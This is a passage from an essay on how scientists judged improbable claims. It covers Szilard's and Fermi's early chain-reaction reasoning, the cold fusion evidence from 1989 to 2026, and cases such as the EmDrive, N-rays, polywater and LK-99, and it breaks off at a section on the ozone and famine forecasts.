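Szilard's defenders answer that his guesses were reasonable at the time. Rutherford had proposed the neutron in 1920, along with heavier neutral particles, and the neutron had since been discovered. Szilard's mistake about beryllium came from other people's measurements. The published masses implied that a beryllium nucleus would release energy when it broke into two helium nuclei and a neutron, but Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong. Inventors also write patents broadly so that rivals cannot get around them with a small change. And Szilard did work out that a chain reaction needs a critical size, beyond which it could cause an explosion.

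These replies show that Szilard was not a crank, but they do not show that his patent was correct. We can easily pick out uranium and the critical size now because we know which parts mattered. His defenders have a stronger point about the doubters, most of whom had never seen the applications. They were rejecting the general idea of getting energy from nuclei, so the patent's flaws cannot explain their doubts.

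The doubters' weakest decision was not to search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements, which he thought would cost about £2,000. He recalled that the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Someone could have thought a chain reaction very unlikely and still considered the search worth £2,000.

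A search by Szilard might well have found something. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons and thought it had made elements heavier than uranium, but much of what it detected was fragments of split nuclei. Szilard would have been looking for the extra neutrons that fission releases, so he might have noticed that nuclei were splitting, which the Rome group missed.

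By late 1938, even Szilard had lost hope. His last candidate, indium, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939.

### Fermi's ten percent

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out that uranium has split |
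| 13 January 1939 | Frisch detects the energetic fragments |
| 25 January 1939 | A team at Columbia University confirms fission |
| About 1 February 1939 | Fermi says "Nuts!" and gives his estimate of ten percent |
| 3 March 1939 | Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission |
| Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that a bomb needs only a few kilograms of uranium-235 |
| 2 December 1942 | The Chicago reactor sustains a chain reaction |

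Fermi said "Nuts!" more than five years after Szilard had his idea, though *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* treats the two as one episode. By February 1939 physicists had found the reaction that Szilard lacked in 1933, but they still did not know whether it released neutrons. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi's ten percent was the chance that it did.

Fermi's estimate was probably too low even on the evidence he had. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do, so the two halves of a uranium nucleus start with too many. Szilard concluded at once that they would emit some. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and within minutes suggested that fission should release neutrons. This was still an inference, because the fragments could also have corrected the imbalance by turning neutrons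 into protons, a familiar kind of radioactive decay.

Fermi had not dismissed the chain reaction, despite saying "Nuts!" He had thought of it independently and discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and he was preparing an experiment. Szilard had also asked him, through Rabi, to keep the matter secret, and Badash and colleagues treat "Nuts!" as Fermi's answer to that request. The exact words come from Szilard, who was recalling an argument with Fermi.

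Some of the other doubts in early 1939 had weaker grounds. Frisch at first reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible because uranium deposits still existed, much as Rutherford had reasoned from the age of the planet. This reasoning failed because ore in the ground is not arranged like a reactor. Fermi's team needed uranium and graphite of unprecedented purity, and had to place the graphite so that it slowed the neutrons.

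Doubts about a *bomb* remained reasonable for another year. Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons were splitting uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. In April 1939 he argued that separating enough of it for a bomb would take a country's entire effort. The United States later built industrial-scale plants to do it. Before Frisch and Peierls's calculation, many physicists thought a bomb would need tons of the material, so they had good reason to doubt that anyone could build one during the war.

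### What should ten percent have led them to do?

Rabi immediately objected to Fermi calling a ten percent chance a "remote possibility". He said ten percent is not remote if it means "we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

The obvious response was to test whether fission released neutrons, and Szilard and Fermi both did. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi confirmed them with a different experiment. In mid-March George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, arranged for Fermi to brief the US Navy. Pegram thought an atomic explosive was unlikely, but he told the Navy that the possibility had to be explored.

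Secrecy was harder. Szilard feared that published results would help Germany build a bomb. Delaying publication made sense if

C < p × q × H

where C is the cost of the delay, p is the probability that a chain reaction would work, q is the probability that secrecy would make a difference, and H is the harm it would prevent. Fermi thought the chance of a chain reaction too small to justify breaking with the tradition of open science. But if a German bomb would be thousands of times worse than a few weeks' delay, it hardly matters whether p is 10 or 90 percent. A low p was a poor reason to refuse.

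Once experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, Fermi agreed to hold back the Columbia papers, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same discovery in March 1939 despite Szilard's plea. Fermi then argued that withholding publication made no sense. Szilard wanted to keep trying because he thought Joliot would fall into line if everyone else stayed silent. In April the Paris team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and within days German scientists had written to Germany's education ministry and War Office about the uses of fission. The papers helped to alert Germany, as Szilard had feared, but he had been unable to stop the Paris team from publishing them.

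Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Szilard's precautions could have been justified even if Fermi was right that the chance of a chain reaction was only ten percent.

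## Why was cold fusion rejected, and has the rejection held?

Scientists tested cold fusion extensively before most of them rejected it. On 23 March 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced that deuterium nuclei had fused in a tabletop cell at room temperature and given off heat. Many physicists were sceptical, but within hours laboratories around the world began trying to repeat the experiment. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), written by an expert panel for the US Department of Energy, estimated that these experiments had cost several tens of millions of dollars in the United States by that November. Physicists looked for neutrons, as they had in 1939 to settle the argument over the chain reaction, but did not find the neutrons they expected.

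### How the cell worked

Deuterium is a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton, and heavy water is water made with it. Pons and Fleischmann placed a palladium rod and a platinum electrode in heavy water, added a lithium compound to make it conduct, and passed a current through it. They used rods 1, 2 and 4 millimetres thick, according to Ventura's *Cold Fusion & The Hype Cycle* (2026). The current splits the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbles off at the platinum, and deuterium, which collects at the palladium. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, and the two chemists proposed that it packed the deuterium nuclei closely enough to fuse.

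They inferred fusion mainly from heat. Some of the electrical energy goes into splitting the water and leaves the cell with the gas, so the cell should give off less heat than the power it takes in. The panel defined the excess as

excess heat = measured heat + 1.53 × I − power in

where I is the current in amperes and 1.53 volts represents the energy needed to split heavy water. Suppose a cell draws 1 ampere at 5 volts. It takes in 5 watts and loses 1.53 watts with the gas, so it should give off 3.47 watts of heat. If the measured heat is 4 watts, the excess is 0.53 watts.

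This calculation assumes that all the gas escapes. If about a third of the deuterium and oxygen recombined inside the cell, ordinary chemistry would supply the extra 0.53 watts. Most of the claimed excesses were well below 1.53 × I, so recombination could have accounted for them. A closed cell avoids the assumption by turning all the gas back into heavy water, so the heat coming out should equal the electrical power going in. Most groups that did this carefully found no excess. Most positive reports also gave the power at a particular time, not the total energy over the whole run, so the apparent excess might have been energy the cell had stored earlier.

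Pons and Fleischmann reported excess heat equal to 5 to 111 percent of the input power in nine cells. They thought the heat had to be nuclear because no chemical reaction could supply so much.

### The missing neutrons

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, one of three things happens. Energies here are in millions of electron volts (MeV).

| Products | Energy released | Share of reactions |
|---|---|---|
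| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 MeV | About half |
| Tritium (the heaviest form of hydrogen) and a proton | 4.03 MeV | About half |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.85 MeV | About one in ten million |

The average is 3.65 MeV. One watt is 6.24 trillion MeV per second, so a watt of fusion power requires

6.24 × 10¹² ÷ 3.65 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

reactions per second. Half of these would release a neutron, which makes about 850 billion neutrons per second. At a distance of one metre, with no shielding, about seven million would pass through each square centimetre every second. That would kill a person within hours.

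Pons and Fleischmann reported neutrons, but the panel noted a billion times too few to account for the heat. Even those neutrons were probably not real. The chemists had inferred them from the gamma rays that water gives off when it captures neutrons, and a group at MIT pointed out that the gamma-ray peak in their data was narrower than their type of detector could produce. Other scientists at the University of Utah then monitored several working cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours. They found no neutrons above the natural background and concluded that each cell emitted at most about one per second.

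### Could palladium change the reaction?

Defenders of cold fusion replied that fusion inside a metal might differ from fusion in an accelerator. For example, every reaction might produce tritium and a proton, with no neutron. But some of the fast tritium nuclei would strike nearby deuterium and fuse with it, which releases neutrons. The panel estimated that this would produce about 100 million neutrons per second for each watt, which detectors would easily have found.

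The other proposal was that nearly every reaction produces helium-4, and that the 24 MeV released heats the metal instead of leaving as a gamma ray. Palladium would have to make this rare reaction more than ten trillion times more common relative to the other two, and also suppress the gamma ray. The panel knew of no way for the surrounding atoms to do this, because which reaction occurs is determined inside the nucleus, on a scale about 10,000 times smaller than an atom.

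Neither proposal explains why the nuclei would fuse at all. They repel each other, and they have to come within about 0.00001 nanometres before they can fuse. Palladium can hold a lot of deuterium, but the nuclei in it stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, farther than the 0.074 nanometres in a molecule of deuterium gas. At the spacing in the gas, a mass of deuterium as large as the Sun would produce about one fusion a year. To match the claims, the rate would have to be at least 10⁴⁰ times higher.

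These objections are much stronger than saying that cold fusion sounds strange, because anyone can check the quantities in them. The panel concluded that cold fusion would require "an entirely new nuclear process" but did not treat this as a disproof. It wrote that even one short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary.

### The failed replications

The panel listed 18 groups that had published their heat measurements or submitted them for publication. Five reported excess heat and 13 did not. Among unpublished reports, 11 described heat or bursts of heat in some cells and 13 described none. The totals, 16 positive reports and 26 negative, are too close for the count alone to settle the matter.

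The negative experiments were generally easier to trust. The Harwell laboratory in Britain ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, along with 14 control cells that used ordinary water instead of heavy water, or platinum instead of palladium. If a control also shows excess heat, the cause is probably a measurement error. The panel's table lists no controls for Pons and Fleischmann. Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June 1989 summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989).

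When a group that had reported excess heat gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually did not find the heat. No cell was reported to be producing excess heat during any of the panel's visits. Proponents blamed differences in the palladium, the current or the length of the run, but the panel found no such differences between experiments that found excess heat and those that did not. The panel did not explain some short bursts of heat that seemed too large to be due to calibration errors alone.

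### What did the official reviews conclude?

The 1989 review was less final than people often remember. The panel found that the experiments "do not present convincing evidence" that the heat came from a nuclear process or would lead to a useful energy source. It opposed a special research programme but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments. It also said nobody could yet state categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

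Proponents asked for a second review in 2003. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises the opinions of 18 reviewers, who split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. But two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions did not find it conclusive, one found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Most reviewers, whether or not they accepted the evidence for excess power, said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work.

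The Department of Energy wrote that these conclusions were "similar to those found in the 1989 review". This is fair about fusion, but it understates how many reviewers accepted the evidence for excess heat. But the reviewers did no experiments of their own, and they were judging a case that proponents had prepared, presented by research groups the proponents had chosen. Nearly all the reviewers thought that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, and none recommended a dedicated federal programme.

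Neither review recommended ending all research, but cold fusion became disreputable anyway. This probably held back research on related questions about hydrogen in metals, since few scientists wanted to work on them. Steven Koonin, a physicist on the 1989 panel, told Physics Today (2004) that nobody could call cold fusion absolutely impossible, but that extraordinary claims need a very high standard of proof.

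### The Google-funded re-examination

In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation, partly because the original rejection might have been premature. The team included about 30 students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists, according to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (2019). The work cost about $10 million. Curtis Berlinguette and his colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect.

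They worked on three kinds of experiment:

- **Palladium filled with deuterium.** They studied how to pack enough deuterium into the metal, which proponents consider essential.
- **Metal powder heated in hydrogen gas.** Researchers in Italy had claimed for years that this produced excess heat. The team built calorimeters, instruments that measure heat, to test the claim, and none of 420 samples showed an excess.
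- **Electrical discharges that drive deuterium into palladium.** A group at Los Alamos had reported tritium from such experiments in the 1990s. The particles in the new apparatus had energies equivalent to more than 18 million degrees Fahrenheit, as Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive*, points out, so the fusion there was "cold" only compared with other fusion experiments.

The 420 samples were nickel powder, as Physics World reported, not palladium in heavy water. They are often cited as a test of the 1989 claim, but they are only indirect evidence against Pons and Fleischmann, though good evidence against the Italian claim. The team's result on palladium was weaker. The team wrote that the debunking was "perhaps premature" because nobody had yet credibly created the required conditions (quoted in Ball, 2019, *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*). Ball,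 a chemist, considers this a hedge and thinks that funding such work lends credibility to fringe science. But the statement is accurate about what the team had tested, and it does not reduce the neutron problem.

### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

Two recent experiments used fast deuterium ions to produce fusion in metals. Berlinguette's group published the first in *Nature* in August 2025. Its device fires deuterium into one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loads more deuterium from the other side. One volt in the cell loaded as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure would. The added deuterium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15 percent, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025).

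The device still used far more energy than its fusion released. The group detected the fusion directly, by its neutrons, rather than by measuring heat. If instruments can count the neutrons from fusion this weak, it is hard to believe that a Utah cell could have produced a watt by the same reactions without anyone detecting the neutrons. The science writer Philip Ball explains in The New World's *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the device is really a small particle accelerator and that its results do not support the Utah claim.

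The 2026 result is more surprising. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils while loading some of the foils with deuterium from behind. *Nature Communications* published the paper on 18 July 2026. Fusion normally becomes exponentially rarer as the ions slow down, because fewer of them get past the repulsion between nuclei. The electrons in a metal partly cancel this repulsion, an effect called screening. Physicists describe it as extra energy:

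effective energy = E + U

where E is the energy of the collision and U is the contribution of the screening. Loading palladium with deuterium raised U from 0.8 to 1.7 thousand electron volts (keV). But below 2.5 keV screening no longer fitted the data. The fusion yield stopped falling and stayed roughly level down to 0.25 keV, where it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for nuclei with no metal around them.

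This number is large mostly because the predicted rate is so small, and it does not vindicate cold fusion. For slower ions, the prediction falls towards zero while the measured yield stays level, so the ratio between them becomes enormous. The reaction rates were still many orders of magnitude too low to produce useful energy. Even the slowest ions had about 10,000 times the typical energy of a particle at room temperature.

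The experiment also came close to testing the Utah idea. When Karahadian and colleagues turned off the beam and kept loading the foils with deuterium, the proton signal fell to the background level, so the foils in their apparatus needed the beam to produce detectable fusion. The test was limited because they used a different electrolyte and were not trying to measure excess heat.

Nobody is sure what causes the plateau. Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026) suggests that electrons and defects in the metal might help nuclei approach each other. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (Czerski, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports similar plateaus in titanium and palladium and proposes that each ion briefly heats a narrow track through the metal, where deuterium nuclei already present fuse with each other. In the team's earlier measurements on zirconium,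 the emitted protons seemed to come from pairs of nuclei almost at rest, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, fusion would still need the beam to make the tracks.

These experiments do weaken one of the 1989 panel's arguments. The panel saw no reason to think that palladium or titanium could make fusion more likely, but under an ion beam they clearly can. However, most of the beam's ions lose their energy in the metal before they can react, the same problem Cockcroft and Walton had with protons. Berkeley Lab's licensing notice (2026) mentions "potential future power generation" as one use of the invention. No published result supports this yet, and the researchers' more immediate hope is for better neutron generators.

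### What do proponents answer?

Proponents' best answer to the failed replications is that the palladium did not contain enough deuterium. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* reports that Michael McKubre's group at SRI International found excess heat in the 1990s only when the palladium's deuterium content, or loading, passed a certain threshold. In the same article, Berlinguette says that such highly loaded palladium is unstable, which makes it hard to measure for long. Low loading could explain why many early attempts failed. But unless experimenters measure the loading in every cell and say beforehand what level should produce heat, they can blame low loading for any negative result.

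The effect could also be real but rare. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reported that closed palladium cells occasionally produced much more energy than chemistry could explain, but with a reproducibility below 6 percent. If 6 percent of cells work, a laboratory that tests 11 has about an even chance of seeing nothing. In 1989, the negative groups whose numbers the panel listed tested about 50 cells in total. If 6 percent of cells work, the chance that all 50 would fail is about 5 percent. If only 3 percent work, it is about 22 percent. The early replications could not rule out a rare effect. However, an occasional instrument fault would produce the same pattern, and the Navy group never found what triggered the heat.

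Proponents also object that critics judge cold fusion by the rules of hot fusion. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, notes that the 1989 conclusions did rest on what physicists knew about hot fusion. Proponents emphasise helium-4 because a new process might have different products. But the helium evidence is weak. In their submission to the 2004 review, proponents reported helium in only five of 16 cells that seemed to produce excess heat, usually at levels close to the background.

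Air contains helium too, which makes such small amounts hard to interpret. A cell producing one watt by this reaction for a full day would make about as much helium as there is in 160 cubic centimetres of air, so a modest leak could produce the same result. The German scientists Paneth and Peters had made this mistake in the 1920s, when they reported that hydrogen had turned into helium in palladium. They then acknowledged that the helium had come from the air.

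New claims continue to appear. In a November 2026 interview (Ventura 2026, *Cold Fusion & LENR*), the French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian reported 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of metal powder in his home laboratory, and said he planned a 100-watt experiment. His reactor runs at nearly 1,000°C, and at that temperature a small error in estimating heat loss could look like excess heat. Other laboratories would need to reproduce the result to confirm it.

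### What would reopen the case?

A convincing experiment would show that a closed cell gave out more energy over its whole run than it took in. The cell would run beside identical cells filled with ordinary water, preferably with the instruments read by people who didn't know which cell was which. Both the 1989 panel and Greco also ask experimenters to look for nuclear products in the same cell. Any helium-4 should increase in proportion to the heat, by about 260 billion atoms per second for each watt, and rise well above its concentration in air. Other laboratories would then have to get the same result by following the same instructions.

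An experiment that showed only excess heat would still be important if others could repeat it. It would reopen the question of whether these cells produce unexplained heat, which divided the 2004 reviewers, but it would not show that fusion was the cause.

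## What other impossible-sounding inventions failed, and which failures sounded reasonable?

Perpetual motion machines and the EmDrive, a rocket engine with no exhaust, conflict with basic laws of physics, and both failed. Other failures looked plausible at first. Many scientists took N-rays (a supposed new radiation) and polywater (a supposed new form of water) seriously. No law ruled out LK-99, a compound that supposedly conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. In 1954 the head of the US atomic energy programme wrongly expected electricity "too cheap to meter".

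| Claim | Did it break a known law? | Deciding evidence | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion | Yes, once physicists knew that energy is conserved | Every design failed, and the law later explained why | Centuries |
| EmDrive | Yes, conservation of momentum | The thrust vanished when testers changed the mounting | About four years from NASA's 2016 result |
| N-rays | No | Their discoverer still saw their spectrum after a visitor removed the prism | About a year and a half |
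| Polywater | No | Impurities explained its properties | About 11 years |
| LK-99 | No | A sample without copper sulphide showed none of the effects | Weeks to four months |

### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would run forever, and usually do useful work, without any supply of energy. One popular design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outward on one side, so that this side always seems heavier. But each weight that falls has to rise again by the same height:

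net work per turn = mgh − mgh − friction

where m is the mass of the weight, g is the strength of gravity and h is the height. The first two terms cancel whatever path the weight takes, and friction then slows the wheel.

Perpetual motion did not always seem obviously impossible. The idea attracted scientists including Robert Boyle and Johann Bernoulli, according to BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine*. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining such machines in 1775, decades before physicists had a general law of energy conservation.

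The Academy's decision was mainly about squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban also covered perpetual motion, but the minutes she quotes from 3 May 1775 mention only squaring the circle. A valet named de la Frainaye had just claimed that π was exactly 256/81, or about 3.16, after defining a square root as one eighth of a number. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the problem since 1686. It said 70 years of experience had shown that criticising them was useless, because the people who sent them could not be dissuaded. It also wanted to end a rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution.

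The Academy had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible. Its *Mémoires* for 1701 remarked that mathematicians would have declared it impossible long ago if they had been willing to settle for strong likelihood. Ferdinand Lindemann proved the impossibility in 1882. The 1775 decision was therefore a judgement about how to spend time, and Jacob found that the academicians disagreed about it. Some, led by Jean d'Alembert, wanted a ban, while others wanted to educate the circle-squarers.

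Refusing to read such papers risks missing a correct one. This risk was smaller for perpetual motion than for mathematics, since an inventor whose machine worked could have used it to power a mill without the Academy's approval.

Lighter engines had weakened Newcomb's argument against flight, which was based on the long history of failed attempts, but no such improvement could help a perpetual motion machine. A better bearing keeps the wheel turning longer, but the falling weight still releases no more energy than was needed to lift it. The ban did not discourage everyone. American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work* dates the heyday of American perpetual-motion inventors to about 1825 to 1910, when steam engines and eventually aeroplanes made other marvels seem possible.

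### The EmDrive

The EmDrive is a closed metal cone with microwaves bouncing around inside it. Its proponents claimed that the tapered shape produced thrust. A rocket moves forward by pushing gas backward, but nothing leaves the closed cone, so its thrust would violate the conservation of momentum. Sutter points out that almost every test of physics also tests this law (*In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust*, 2021).

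The EmDrive would also violate the conservation of energy. An engine with thrust F, moving at speed v, adds kinetic energy to the craft at the rate F × v. Suppose 1,000 watts of power produced a thrust of one thousandth of a newton at any speed. Above 1,000 kilometres per second, the craft would gain kinetic energy faster than the engine used energy, which would make it a perpetual motion machine.

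In 2016 a team at NASA's Eagleworks laboratory reported measuring a small thrust from an EmDrive. Martin Tajmar's group at the Technical University of Dresden then built its own EmDrive and tested it in a vacuum chamber. In the most revealing test, described in *NASA's 'Impossible' Space Engine Tested* (Drake, 2018), the group cut the power going into the cone until it contained almost no microwaves. The instruments still registered thrust, so microwaves could not be the cause. The group suspected that the Earth's magnetic field was pushing on the power cables, and warned in its conference abstract, reprinted in *Team tests feasibility of EmDrive and Mach Effect Thrusters* (2018), that poorly shielded cables were a major source of false thrust.

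James Woodward, who had proposed a different thruster that needs no propellant, agreed that magnetism was the leading explanation. But he objected that the Dresden tests used very little power, so noise could have hidden a real signal.

Tajmar's group later tested the configuration that NASA had used. Sutter reports that the group first reproduced a thrust similar to NASA's, but the thrust disappeared when they suspended the engine from a point. The engine had been heating up and warping its mountings on the balance, which shifted the balance's zero. Tajmar concluded that his measurements refuted all EmDrive claims "by at least three orders of magnitude", so any real thrust had to be less than a thousandth of what proponents had claimed.

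This was stronger evidence than failing to find thrust, because the group could produce the false signal and remove it. The group's main explanation had changed from magnetism to heat, so it was right to call the first one tentative. Magnetism and heat can both cause errors in a balance sensitive enough to measure millionths of a newton.

### N-rays

René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced in 1903 that he had discovered N-rays. Physicists had discovered X-rays and radioactivity only a few years before, so another kind of ray did not seem far-fetched. According to Citizendium's *N Ray*, dozens of other laboratories reported confirming his results in 1903 and 1904. Blondlot also reported that bricks left in sunlight gave off the rays for hours afterwards. But observers usually detected the rays by judging by eye, in the dark, whether something faintly lit had become slightly clearer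 or brighter.

Many leading physicists outside France saw nothing. According to The Skeptic's *From the archive*, some of them discussed the problem at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and decided to send Robert Wood, an optics expert from Johns Hopkins University, to Blondlot's laboratory. Wood visited in September 1904 and watched experiments for three hours.

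In one of Blondlot's experiments, an aluminium prism supposedly bent the N-rays and spread them into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat his observations. Blondlot said he saw the same pattern as before, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*. The pattern should have disappeared if the prism had been producing it.

Blondlot's photographs were also open to bias, though they seemed more objective than his eyesight. Wood's letter to *Nature*, partly reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, explains that the experimenter knew when the screens had moved and might unconsciously expose one side of the plate for a fraction of a second longer than the other. Wood suggested that Blondlot's camp repeat the experiment jointly with Rubens and Lummer, who had failed to reproduce it.

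Wood's trick tested only one observer directly, but it undermined the other confirmations too, because most of them depended on similar judgements of faint light. The number of laboratories that agreed with Blondlot was weak evidence, since they could all make the same mistake. Blondlot never accepted that he had been wrong.

### Polywater

According to Time's *Science: Doubts about Polywater*, the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin reported in 1962 a form of water that was denser than ordinary water, bent light more and evaporated less readily. It attracted much more attention in June 1969, when results from the University of Maryland spectroscopist Ellis Lippincott and his coworkers suggested that it was a new compound made of linked water molecules. *Anomalous water: polywater or impurities?* (Rothenberg, 1970) describes vigorous attacks on that claim over the following year.

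Chemical analysis was the obvious test, but it was difficult because researchers made the substance in such tiny amounts. London South Bank University's website on water puts the samples at less than a microgram. Dennis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Labs, compared polywater with sweat instead. He wrung out his T-shirt after playing handball, evaporated the sweat and measured how the residue absorbed infrared light. Its spectrum resembled that of polywater. Since ordinary contamination could produce a similar spectrum, polywater's spectrum was poor evidence for a new form of water.

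Not all polywater was sweat, though people often remember this as proof that it was. According to the university's account, sweat was very unlikely in the original experiments but possible in samples that others later prepared in a hurry. Some samples contained only silica, which had dissolved from the quartz containers. Chemists had not expected this because quartz normally holds water without noticeably dissolving.

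Deryagin at first replied that the strange properties remained after he removed the contaminants. Physics Today's *Anomalous water: an end to the anomaly* (1973) reported that he now agreed with his opponents that impurities caused the properties.

### LK-99

Superconductors carry electric current with no resistance, but at ordinary pressure the known ones work only when strongly cooled. In July 2023 a team in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature. The team's main evidence was that the material's resistance fell sharply as it cooled and that a piece of it seemed to levitate over a magnet.

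The samples also contained copper sulphide. In August, *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023) reported that the resistivity of copper sulphide falls by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at about 385 kelvin (112°C), when its crystal structure changes. On an ordinary graph, a fall this large looks like a fall to zero. A mixture of LK-99 and copper sulphide showed the same sharp fall near the temperature in the original claim, but its resistance did not reach zero.

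That showed that the impurity, copper sulphide, could explain the result. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) had tested whether the effects remained without it. Samples made by the published recipe reproduced the odd electrical and magnetic behaviour, and pure copper sulphide showed matching changes. A sample of LK-99 without copper sulphide showed none of these changes and barely conducted electricity.

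Some experiments gave less clear results. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) questioned whether an impurity of about 5 percent could explain all the magnetic effects, and cited a group that reported superconductivity below 110 kelvin (−163°C). But its own samples showed no superconductivity, and the other group's result, even if confirmed, would not have supported the claim of superconductivity at room temperature. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) attributed the varied results to uneven samples and an imprecise recipe.

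### Electricity too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He was well placed to know about nuclear power, and he soon repeated the forecast on the radio, comparing electricity with water that was too cheap to be metered. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. Electricity was still metered when he died in 1974 and is still metered today.

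Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which was still secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found no support for this in Strauss's papers. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, he notes that the speech was about fission, and that reporters had asked about "atomic piles" (fission reactors) when Strauss repeated the forecast. When Strauss discussed fusion publicly in 1955, he called it a "very long range" prospect. But Wellock also notes that Strauss had told his audience the predictions were his own and not the government's.

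Many people in the electricity industry rejected this forecast at once, though it is a famous example of a respectable one. The president of one electricity company called it a "myth" because fuel was a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounted for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel would still leave the customer paying $80 for the power station, the wires and the staff. *Electrical World*, a trade journal, called the idea a "delusion".

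William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter, made a narrower forecast after hearing the speech. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete with it. His forecast sounded more careful, but he assumed too readily that cheap fuel would mean cheap electricity. A decade later, coal, oil and gas plants still competed successfully with nuclear ones.

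Strauss made other hopeful predictions in the same speech, so we can check them together as a short list made in advance. He expected the next generation to know great regional famines only from history, but a famine in Ethiopia killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 1980s. He expected people to live "far longer" as scientists came to understand ageing. Life expectancy in the United States has since risen from about 70 to nearly 80, which is a real gain but hardly "far longer", and scientists still do not fully understand ageing. His forecast of fast air travel with little danger was much more accurate. His overall record is therefore better than the electricity forecast alone would suggest.

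### False effects and costly technologies

Strauss was wrong about the price of nuclear power, but reactors do generate electricity, and more money and better engineering could make it cheaper. Blondlot's N-rays did not exist, so no amount of money would have improved them. Critics should ask what else could produce the signal when they suspect an effect is false, and what each part costs when a technology is expensive.

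Claims that are easier to test can fail sooner. Researchers tested LK-99 within weeks because the team had published a recipe and anyone could compare the material with pure copper sulphide. Polywater took much longer, partly because so little of it existed. Time estimated that all the polywater in the world's laboratories would hardly fill a vodka glass. No single experiment could refute Strauss's forecast, and its reference to "our children" put the deadline decades away.

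LK-99 failed, but another material might still superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Nuclear electricity could also become much cheaper, but a supplier could not stop metering it unless both generation and delivery became cheaper.

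## Why did the ozone warning hold up while the forecast of mass famine failed?

Customers still pay for electricity, so Strauss's forecast that it would be free was clearly wrong. A warning of disaster is harder to judge, because people may act on it and prevent the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The damage occurred, and governments then banned most uses of CFCs. Ehrlich (1968) predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they did not.

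Molina and Rowland had found a chemical process that would continue for as long as people released CFCs. Ehrlich assumed that recent trends in births and harvests would continue, but people were already changing both.

### Who ridiculed the two warnings?

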